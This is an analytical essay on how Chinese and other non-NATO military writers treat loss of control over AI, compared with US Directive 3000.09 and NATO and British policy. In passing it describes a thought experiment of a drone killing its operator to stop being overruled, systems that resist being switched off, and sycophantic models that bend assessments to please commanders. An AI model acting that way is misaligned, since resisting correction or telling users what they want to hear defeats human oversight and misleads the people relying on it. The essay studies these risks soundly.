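# How militaries outside NATO write about losing control of AI

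## What loss of control means, and how Western militaries write about it

In military writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer foresee, direct or stop its actions or their consequences. The United States issued its first rules on autonomous weapons in 2012, and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) agreed on common principles for military AI in 2021. Outside the alliance, officers, officials and diplomats in China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran write about related dangers in army newspapers, professional journals, official frameworks and speeches at the United Nations (UN).

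South Korea and Japan are also outside NATO, but as US allies they largely use Western terms, so comparing them with the West would add little. The other five states are harder to compare, partly because "loss of control" can mean several different things.

### Five senses of the phrase

The plainest sense of losing control is *malfunction*, in which a machine does something its makers and users did not intend and no enemy is involved. In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun of the South African army fired out of control during an exercise and killed nine soldiers. Officials later blamed a mechanical fault. The gun had no AI in the present sense, but weapons testers try to prevent this kind of accident.

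*Deference* is a human failure in which a commander or operator accepts a machine's output when they ought to judge it. In March 2003 the computer of a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

In *runaway escalation*, a crisis moves faster than political leaders can decide, even if every machine and operator follows orders. Wong and colleagues at the research institute RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

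*Subversion* means that an enemy corrupts a system's data, deceives its sensors or takes it over. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described an indirect version in a letter about American autonomous weapons. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, which gives an adversary a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing one.

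The last sense is *resistance*, in which an advanced AI works against the people who try to correct it or switch it off. The best-known military example is a thought experiment that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, described at a London conference in May 2023. In it, a drone killed its operator because the operator kept forbidding strikes. Hamilton presented this as a simulation, but later said that nobody had run one.

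Real incidents mix these kinds of failure. The Patriot's computer malfunctioned before its crew deferred to it, and a spoofed sensor can look like a broken one for a long time. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Better testing will catch some malfunctions but won't help a commander who trusts a screen too readily. Better-trained operators won't slow down a crisis between two governments. A stop button is a good remedy for most malfunctions but may not work on a system that acts to prevent its use.

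### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Writers usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of decisions. A person *in* the loop must approve each action, a person *on* the loop can watch and intervene, and a person *out* of the loop has no part once the system starts.

The US Department of Defense sorts weapons differently in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but a person can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written in the summer of 2026, matches the semi-autonomous class roughly to "in the loop" and the operator-supervised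 class to "on the loop". The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons, so an American official can without contradiction call a weapon autonomous and say that a human supervises it.

A weapon's technical capabilities also don't settle whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator must still decide whether to strike. The drone could run as an autonomous weapon, but its users reportedly choose to run it as a semi-autonomous one. Conversely, a semi-autonomous weapon could end up acting as an autonomous one. For example, a brigade might send a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for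 single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice of target still covers those tanks.

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, many states demand "meaningful human control", which requires that people understand a weapon well enough, and keep enough authority over it, to answer for its use. The United States has preferred different wording for the human role.

### Automation bias and black boxes

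A person in the loop may control very little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted other instruments they knew to be accurate. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), put national-security scenarios to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with a little knowledge of AI leaned towards over-trust, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short familiarisation course might therefore do harm if officers respond the same way, but that is a big assumption because the study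 sampled the general public.

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 argued that AI may generate targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approval step of a few seconds meets the definition of "in the loop", even though the person approving the target may not exercise any judgement.

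American officers disagree about how much targeting to leave to machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recounts a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he, as a platoon leader, authorised fire on the wrong position and two of his own Rangers were wounded. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the same conclusion. He argues that machines may select targets in open sky or open sea, but that close combat on the ground requires judgement that computation cannot supply. His own story is awkward evidence for this, because the error came from a person trusting inputs that agreed with one another, and Ramos grants that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story does support his narrower claim that a machine should inform the decision and a person should make it and answer for it, as he did to his commander by radio.

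The other obstacle to control is technical. Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot read off why one led to the other. Modern AI models are largely black boxes, because training, rather than a person, sets their millions or billions of numerical weights. Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules* that a small change in the training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so a weapons tester cannot assume that last month's results hold for this month's version. Armies meanwhile want to retrain models on fresh battlefield data, and a full round of testing can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next version.

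### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed of the Western texts. It binds the whole US Department of Defense, and the current published version took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central rule requires designers to build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever it uses force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, made that point about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and it also holds for the 2023 text.

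The department deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. Just Security points to a 2016 US statement at the UN that the right level of judgement varies with the setting. This makes sense, because a ship's crew under missile attack cannot approve every defensive shot, while the controllers of a drone over a town often have time to look again. But without a definition, outsiders can hardly ever show that a given weapon falls below the standard.

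The directive relies heavily on two definitions. "Failure" covers any actual or perceived loss of intended function, and the listed causes include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys, enemy cyber-attack and unexpected situations on the battlefield. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, rather than reducing risk as far as possible.

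These definitions put malfunction and subversion into one category and treat both as engineering problems. The testing duties follow from that:

- Testers must try each system in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour.
- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input.
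- After fielding, the service that owns the weapon must test software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. It must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.
- Engineers must be able to reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised systems that fire at objects rather than people to defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

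The directive partly covers deference. It requires displays to be readily understandable and the services to train operators in what the system can and cannot do, but it has no separate test for whether operators actually question the machine. It does not cover runaway escalation, because an attack that a commander intended is not an unintended engagement, even if it starts a war nobody wanted. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons, which leaves the status of much planning and targeting software uncertain. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should now count as a weapon system in its own right. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

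### What Washington changed in 2025 and 2026

The directive's text has so far been more stable than the institutions around it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a staff cut of about half at the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that sets the directive's standards for realistic testing. The next year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In September 2025 an executive order gave the Department of Defense the secondary name Department of War, so newer documents address a "Secretary of War".

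In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures that the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and orders faster adoption. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year afterwards. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and "steerability" as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards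 given objectives. These definitions are the closest these American texts come to the problem of an AI resisting control, but the memorandum does not describe an AI that acts against its supervisors. It gives more attention to suppliers, and requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable a military AI system or alter it without the government's knowledge and approval.

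The 2023 directive appears to have remained the working rule after the deadline passed. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described its senior review in the present tense and treated revising the directive as one of several proposals. This is only weak evidence, because the Pentagon could have changed its practice without publishing a new text.

Congress has taken a somewhat different approach. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what the phrase requires: a human must be able to supervise the system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.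 The draft, which is not law, also urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons. Meanwhile the Pentagon has begun to organise for wider use. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command devoted to such systems.

### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO's principles are much shorter. The alliance adopted six of them with its AI strategy in October 2021 and kept them when it revised the strategy in July 2024. *Governability* bears most directly on loss of control. Under this principle, allies are to use AI applications for their intended functions, with appropriate interaction between human and machine. They must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording closely follows a principle that the Pentagon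 adopted in February 2020 and repeats in Directive 3000.09.

Governability covers more than weapons, so it applies to the planning software that the American directive may miss. But it assumes that somebody will notice the behaviour is unintended, which an operator with automation bias fails to do, and that the off switch will work. Both assumptions are reasonable for an ordinary malfunction, but the switch may not work on a system that resists supervision, and in a fast crisis operators may use even a working switch too late. The principle is also a political commitment among allies, who must each turn it into national rules.

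Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its policy in 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as open to interpretation as the American wording. In November 2024 the ministry published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which turns the policy into instructions for the whole life of a system, from planning and data to use and retirement. It covers AI across defence, including office software, and requires each defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for its AI. The British rules spread responsibility across everyone who builds, buys or uses a system, while the American rules concentrate on the moment of attack. The British rules also require the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs well enough for their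 role, which is difficult when the system's inner workings are opaque.

### How much authority a text carries

Directive 3000.09 and Ramos's article are both American military writing, but only the directive is US policy. Likewise, an article by a Chinese colonel or a Russian staff-college lecturer is not in itself Chinese or Russian policy. The table ranks the common kinds of source by how far each commits the institution behind it.

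| Kind of source | Whose word it is | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and directives | The high command or ministry | What personnel have orders to do | Whether they do it, or how often leaders grant exceptions |
| Diplomatic statement | The government | The position a state will defend abroad | How its forces train and fight |
| Official newspaper | Editors who answer to the command | Which worries leaders allow officers to air | Binding policy |
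| Military journal | The individual author | How informed officers reason and disagree | The view of the institution |
| Procurement notice | A purchasing office | What a unit is trying to buy | General policy, or whether the product works |

The order would change if the question were about practice. A procurement notice has almost no authority as a statement of policy, but it can be better evidence of what an army is doing than a speech in Geneva, because somebody has to spend money on it. Diplomatic statements rank high because governments clear them, but diplomats write them for rivals and allies to hear. Newspapers rank in the middle, though they are hard to place. The *PLA Daily* is the official paper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). It prints opinion columns beside authoritative editorials, and a count of its articles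 measures editorial attention rather than what units do.

Much is unknown even about the top row, in open societies as well as closed ones. DefenseScoop (2026) notes that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons have gone through the review. Just Security found no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no direct official statement that it has not.

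## Chinese military studies of unreliable AI

The PLA calls rebuilding its forces and methods around AI "intelligentization." Chinese planners describe it as the last of three overlapping stages. In the first, mechanization, the PLA acquires large numbers of modern weapons. In the second, informatization, it links them and collects the data they produce. In the third, AI is supposed to sort that data and automate part of decision-making and combat. Xi Jinping, who heads the Communist Party and the Central Military Commission, called for faster "military intelligentization" at a party congress in October 2017. He used the word three times at the next congress in 2022.

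The term "intelligentized warfare" has stayed vague. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) found neither a definition nor a formal plan. By then, a strategy text from China's National Defense University had made intelligentized warfare its main model of future conflict (Mayer, *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, 2025), but a university text does not have the force of an order. Most of the public discussion, including of what might go wrong, therefore appears in articles by individual officers and engineers. Researchers in Japan and the United States have read large numbers of these articles.

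### Three surveys of the literature

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) is the widest study of the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed every article on military theory that the newspaper printed in 2023, about 370 in all. Of these, 132, more than a third, dealt with intelligentization or the military use of AI. He counted 40 on military decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on operations to influence what people think and feel, and 10 on building a picture of the battlefield. Others covered training, logistics and weapons development.

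The dangers described in these articles go well beyond faulty equipment. Unmanned weapons may run out of control and act against their operators' intentions. Accidental or deliberate bias in training data may cause malfunctions. Unmanned weapons also make an unintended first strike more likely, and operations may move faster than political decisions until a crisis escalates. Violent conflict may become more frequent and breach the ethics and law of war. Takagi's survey shows that the official paper printed these worries, but he doesn't say how often. He also wrongly writes that intelligentization did not come up at the 2017 congress, though the error doesn't affect his figures.

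Professional journals allow more technical detail. Bresnick (2024) studied them in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He searched a Chinese journal database for the years 2020 to 2022, read 130 relevant articles and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI, and many distrusted the systems then available. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treats a recommendation to develop some technology as a sign that the PLA lacks it. That is often a fair guess, but engineers also recommend work on things that already function, so his approach may make the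 literature look gloomier than it is.

The most recent of the three surveys is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND. It covers more than 100 articles from 16 journals and from newspapers, from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research aims to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The PLA authors name three kinds of difficulty: scarce data and weak algorithms, officers who know too little about AI, and new openings for an enemy.

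Wang and colleagues also found little about AI that acts beyond human control, and little about escalation, which both earlier surveys had found in plenty. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which are bound to turn up authors who worry about accidental war. The RAND list includes journals such as *Acta Automatica Sinica* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where an engineer writing about target tracking has no reason to discuss how wars begin. The RAND team could also see only the abstracts of some articles. The team suggests that PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks, may write about them in restricted journals, or may leave them to civilian specialists. The gap is therefore weak evidence that PLA researchers overlook these risks.

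### How the failures arise

Most of the failures these authors describe begin with data. Engineers train a typical recognition model on labelled examples, such as images a person has marked "tank" or "lorry", and adjust it until its answers match the labels. The model can then sort new images, provided they resemble the training images.

The PLA is short of good examples for training AI. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and some of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied say that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy report that the military still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Wang and colleagues found that the shortage persisted in 2024 and 2025, with underwater sensing and complex air combat among the difficult cases. Chinese engineers propose to fill the gap with simulated data, or with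 methods that can learn from a few examples. Both should help in places, but a simulator contains only the enemy behaviour that its programmers thought to include.

Collecting more raw data doesn't solve the problem, because reconnaissance data and intercepted communications arrive without labels. A driverless-car company can pay people to mark the pedestrians in its footage, but an intelligence officer looking at a blurred shape under a tarpaulin may not know what it is, and the enemy has reason to conceal it.

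Chinese military attention to AI's data problems has grown quickly. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) ran keyword searches on the *PLA Daily* and found nine articles linking AI to data quality in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. The newspaper's coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, so the share that deals with data quality rose from about 1% to 3%. Officers who falsify their reports also damage the data, which is as much a political problem as a technical one.

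An enemy can exploit a model's dependence on data before and during a war. Beforehand, hackers may contaminate the training data so that the finished model contains errors. During the fighting, the enemy can deceive a sound model with decoys, camouflage, fake signals or "adversarial samples", which are inputs designed to make a model misclassify them. Some of the writers Bresnick cites add that a force may not know whether an adversary has already entered its networks, in which case it could not tell which of its data to distrust. The PLA can also use the same knowledge offensively. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 and concluded that the PLA was likely to concentrate on degrading its adversaries' data and software.

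Several authors in Takagi's survey object that current models find correlations without identifying what causes what, a problem that clean, well-labelled data does not fix. If the tanks in the training images always stand on muddy ground, a model may learn to detect mud and then fail to recognise tanks on dry ground. They make a similar complaint about language models such as ChatGPT, which predict the next word from patterns in their training text. On military subjects that the text did not cover, these authors expect answers no better than random.

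Such errors matter more because people struggle to foresee them. Authors in the CSET sample call the difficulty of explaining a model's output one of the main bottlenecks in AI, because an officer who cannot see the reason for a recommendation cannot easily judge whether it is good. Articles reviewed by Wang and colleagues add that machines make mistakes no person would make, which users may therefore overlook. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which staff see only the explanations that fit the system's existing patterns. These problems get worse when commanders defer to the machine.

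Testing should catch many of these faults before a system reaches a unit, but the Chinese writers Bresnick studied point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may meet, and that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous. Parts that work separately may also fail together, so testers must try a drone alone and then in its swarm. The same writers say the PLA lacked common standards for this testing. Lim found *PLA Daily* articles warning of a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on a narrow set of examples does well in its evaluation but badly outside it.

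### A model that learned from exercises

To see how these weaknesses combine, suppose a PLA unit wants software that finds enemy missile launchers in drone images. Its engineers train a model on images from exercises, in which half of the vehicles are launchers and half are ordinary lorries. The troops playing the enemy follow their manual and park every launcher under the same type of netting. The engineers then test the model on exercise images they kept out of training. It flags 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the lorries, so 95% of its alarms are correct.

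In the war, the drones photograph 1,000 vehicles, of which only 20 are launchers. If the model performs as well as it did in the test, it flags 19 launchers and 49 of the 980 lorries. The model has not changed, but launchers are rarer than in the test, so only 28% of its alarms are now correct.

It will probably perform worse than that, because it has partly learned to recognise netting. The real enemy hides its launchers in barns and throws nets over farm lorries. Say the model now flags 40% of the launchers and 15% of the lorries:

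| Situation | Launchers flagged | Lorries flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise test, 500 launchers and 500 lorries | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| War, 20 launchers and 980 lorries, same skill | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| War, after the enemy changes its habits | 8 | 147 | 5% |

The screen may still show "95%" beside each target, because that figure comes from the exercises. A larger test would not have exposed the fault if its images came from the same exercises. The unit also learns little from its strikes unless somebody can reach each burnt-out vehicle, identify it and label the image.

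In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a similar failure in a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well under perfect conditions but poorly after a subtle change. It was right about 25% of the time while estimating its own accuracy at 90%, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

### Overrating AI or betting on it

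Takagi asks in his title whether the PLA overestimates AI. He also considers the alternative that the PLA knows AI's weaknesses and is betting on it anyway.

Plenty of published Chinese work overestimates AI. One Chinese author suggested that *Star Wars* would become reality, according to Bassler and Noon. Some writers in *PLA Daily* in 2023 expected AI to progress from advising commanders to drafting whole operational plans and then to dominating decisions in battle. As evidence that AI could surpass most commanders, they cited its high scores in the US bar exam and a biology olympiad. They also pointed to AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and suggested that AI could learn to predict wars without human experience of war.

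Neither comparison is convincing. Unlike a war, an exam has an answer key. Go has fixed and complete rules, so a computer can play millions of practice games that are as good as real ones. Nobody can simulate war that accurately, and the other PLA authors' complaints about data result largely from this.

A further argument in the *PLA Daily* is that many present difficulties of warfare might no longer matter once AI changes how armies fight. It compares them to the manure from London's 300,000 horses in the early twentieth century, a serious problem that disappeared when motor cars replaced carriages. The analogy doesn't fit deception, because enemies deceive on purpose and will look for new ways to deceive a new kind of army.

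Takshashila's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026), from an Indian research institution, makes the related charge that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around missing combat experience and immature doctrine, and that doing so may hide weaknesses in training and planning. Earlier evidence is mixed. None of the 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read proposed using AI to make up for PLA officers' failings, and some of the writers Bresnick studied doubt that data can ever give a weapon combat experience. However, poor officers and missing experience are different problems, and the literature may have changed since 2020.

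Chinese military writers have warned one another against too much enthusiasm for AI. In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) told readers of the navy's official newspaper to reject both contempt for AI and the belief that it can do everything. The US Naval War College published a translation. Many of the authors Bresnick reviews call AI a double-edged sword but still favour developing it, because they see it as the PLA's best chance of beating a stronger opponent.

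Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and knows that its reform may rest on an overestimate. His precedent for an overestimate is the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet, who claimed in the 1920s that bombing alone could win wars. The Second World War proved him wrong. Takagi also gives a precedent for success. In the 1920s German officers worked out how to use tanks while the technology was still immature, and in 1940 they defeated a French army that had more and better tanks.

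His conclusion that the reform is a knowing bet goes somewhat further than a survey of articles can support. Different PLA officers wrote the articles, and the one who writes about London's horses may never have read the one who writes about unlabelled data. The reform is a knowing bet only if somebody in authority weighed the doubts and decided to go ahead, which newspaper articles cannot establish. But any commander who read his own army's paper would have seen the doubts, so plain ignorance is unlikely.

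Overconfidence is easier to find in the proposed solutions. Papers in the CSET sample recommend blockchain to prevent data tampering, 5G networks for drone swarms, and quantum computing to combine data from different sensors. An army may know that its systems are unreliable today and still misjudge how soon they will improve. AI models have become much more capable since 2023, which strengthens the case for optimism about planning and analysis, but a better model does not give an army a record of recent combat.

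The PLA is still eager to adopt AI. In April 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentary urged faster adoption and treated the US-Israeli campaign against Iran as a turning point for AI in war, as Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The campaign gave Chinese officers an example to cite, but probably little of the data that the two attacking forces collected. There are some signs that adoption is slower in practice. Wang and colleagues found reports of units using AI in warehouses, but only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up combat decisions or coordinates groups of weapons. Caution would explain this difference, but so would secrecy or immature technology. Spending on testing would be better evidence of caution, as would a case in which the PLA held back a system that had failed its trials.

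### Comparison with the American definitions

In the launcher example, each of the 147 wrongly flagged lorries could lead to what US Directive 3000.09 calls an unintended engagement. Missing the 12 launchers is a failure in the directive's sense but not an unintended engagement, even though those launchers may go on to destroy the unit. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Chinese authors worry about those too, but they also treat lost effectiveness as a danger in its own right. One *PLA Daily* article in Lim's collection warns that a model with skewed training data may direct fire at secondary targets. Under the American definition, such a strike might not count as an unintended engagement if the commander had also meant to attack targets of that type.

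The Chinese articles and the 2023 US Department of Defense directive agree on many causes, including cyber-attack, jamming and decoys. They differ most over training data. As Human Rights Watch observed, the directive repeats its list of causes from the 2012 version, and the list is dated. It names coding errors but not unrepresentative data, which has to fit under the last entry, "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", as FAS, an American scientists' organisation, quoted it from the earlier text. Other passages partly fill this gap by requiring data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and AI that can withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. The Chinese articles still have the better starting point for systems built on machine learning, because they begin with the data.

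Chinese authors also count escalation among the dangers, which the directive does not cover.

The directive carries more authority than the Chinese studies. It names the officials who must test and approve a weapon, although the Pentagon has since ordered cuts to its testing staff. None of the three surveys reports a Chinese rule on how much failure is acceptable or who may refuse a system that fails. Chinese writers cited by Bresnick were still asking for common test standards in 2022. According to Wang and colleagues, scholars at the PLA's Army Research Institute have since developed a framework for assessing how vulnerable different AI systems are, but no unit is obliged to use a research framework.

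## The Chinese army newspaper on commanders who defer to machines

Chinese engineers mostly attribute unreliable AI to data and algorithms, while writers in the *PLA Daily* often blame the commander. In their articles, an officer loses control by relying on AI until he stops judging for himself. This can happen even when the software works as intended.

The newspaper published several more articles on this subject in 2026. In June, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao (2026), in *A Dialectical View of Precise Command*, warned that too much information can create new kinds of battlefield fog, and that an officer who takes "precise" command too literally may misjudge the situation or become rigid. According to *The Uncertainty of Intelligentized Command* (2026), published in November, uncertainty remains in every link of the chain of command, and AI has made it harder to see. *How Command Competence Can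 Meet the Challenge of Algorithms* (2026), published on 3 December, assigns calculation and pattern recognition to algorithms, and value judgements and "ultimate responsibility" to people.

Some *PLA Daily* articles about controlling AI do not mention commanders. In *Mastering the Fine Steed of AI*, Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua (2026) recommend new laws, better safety technology and international cooperation, and describe AI safety as ultimately a technical problem. But they were writing about national AI policy, and the newspaper's articles about combat put much more emphasis on the commander.

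### An assistant that agrees too readily

On 9 June 2026 the newspaper published an article on "AI sycophancy", the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear even when it contradicts the facts. The article called sycophancy a "severe threat" to the PLA and far more dangerous in war than in daily life, according to Liu in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

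The cause is largely how developers train language models. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Since people often prefer to hear that they are right, the model learns to agree with them. The June article likewise blames training methods and human feedback. It warns that in a headquarters, such a model may distort its assessments to support a choice the commander has already made, and leave out the alternatives. The article lists command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming among the areas at risk, and expects more miscalculation, heavier losses and more collateral damage.

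Suppose a commander is 60% sure that the enemy will land on the northern of two beaches. If an analyst who gets such questions right 80% of the time independently reaches the same view, the commander's confidence should rise to about 86%. A sycophantic model would agree with him whichever beach the enemy had chosen, so its agreement is not evidence and his confidence should stay at 60%. He may not be able to tell the two endorsements apart, and the model's may be better presented.

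Western researchers had raised the same problem a year earlier. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines sycophancy in the decision-support software that armies use for targeting and planning. Kwik recommends both better design and better training, according to the Asser Institute, the Dutch research centre where he works.

Sycophancy, in which a machine's output is shaped to match the officer's opinion, is almost the reverse of automation bias, in which the officer accepts the machine's output too readily. In both cases, the headquarters appears to have two independent opinions when it has only one.

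### The human as the last "gate"

On 8 December the *PLA Daily* published Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan's *Effectively Mastering Intelligence While Embracing It* (2026). They favour using AI in command but attach a warning to each of the four benefits they describe.

Sun and Li first warn that the live battlefield map can give a commander the feeling of a "God's-eye view" while the enemy uses deepfakes, contaminated data and tricks that deceive algorithms. They tell commanders to cross-check their information and keep doubting it.

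They write that some commanders come to depend on software whose plans come quickly and look nearly perfect, and even give up the final decision on matters of life and death. They argue that a person must be the last and most important "gate" in any decision, because machines can help an army act correctly but people still have to decide what the right goal is. If the system issues orders during an operation that logically conflict with the operational plan, the commander must intervene at once and take back the authority to decide.

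A commander can apply this rule only when he sees a conflict between the machine's output and his plan, and a machine's worst errors may fit the plan. The sycophantic model described in the June article would rarely trigger the rule, because it tends to support whatever the commander already believes. The rule can also lead a commander to overrule a machine that is right. If the plan sends a column through a valley and the software reroutes it because sensors have just detected mines, a commander who restores the plan sends his vehicles into the mines. "Intervene" could mean checking before overruling, but Sun and Li don't explain how to tell whether the machine or the plan is wrong.

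Their other two warnings are in tension. Modern networks let a senior officer direct a single front-line unit, and Sun and Li tell him to focus on the whole battle instead. But they also warn against delegating too much to units that can find and strike targets on their own. Such units may scatter the force and waste its fire. Without firm rules, they may pursue destruction for its own sake, break the rules of engagement and even cross the red lines of war and the bottom lines of politics. Sun and Li therefore want the commander to keep a "moderate" degree of control over the main actions, the key points and the thresholds for action. The article does not define "moderate", which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

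Five minutes before posting this article, the PLA's website had posted another from the same day's newspaper, with a much more relaxed view of delegation. *A Glimpse of the Inner Workings of Intelligent Battle Management* (Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin, 2026) describes a force in which the system sends a list of tasks to all units, rather than a headquarters assigning targets one by one. Each unit weighs its own condition, the effort of moving and its chances of survival. The units compare results, and the one best placed "claims" the target. If the enemy destroys that unit, another takes over.

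People still set limits in this design. The commander states his intent, and planning software turns it into tasks with hard constraints, such as boundaries on movement. Before the battle, engineers load the same trained model, which includes the rules of engagement, onto every unit. Units that cannot communicate can then still reach similar judgements and coordinate by watching each other through optical and infrared sensors.

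A commander could hardly take back authority from units in that condition. If jamming has cut their links, his order to stop may not reach them, and he must rely on limits he set beforehand. The shared model also creates a danger that Zhang Long and colleagues do not discuss when they describe its advantages. Officers who think differently may catch one another's mistakes, but units with the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

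Enthusiasm for automated decisions also reaches fairly high in the PLA. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, has proposed in the journal *China Military Science* that AI should automate decision-making in real time, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of AI in Future Wars* (Syzov, 2026). Some writers in Takagi's survey have similar hopes. A second article in the same issue proposed algorithms that help commanders process information and make their plans, which is closer to Sun and Li's view.

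### How common the reassurance is

Two articles are too few to show what a newspaper usually prints. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, assembled more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or party control. Among these, he counted 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, or roughly three a week, that explicitly give the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander.

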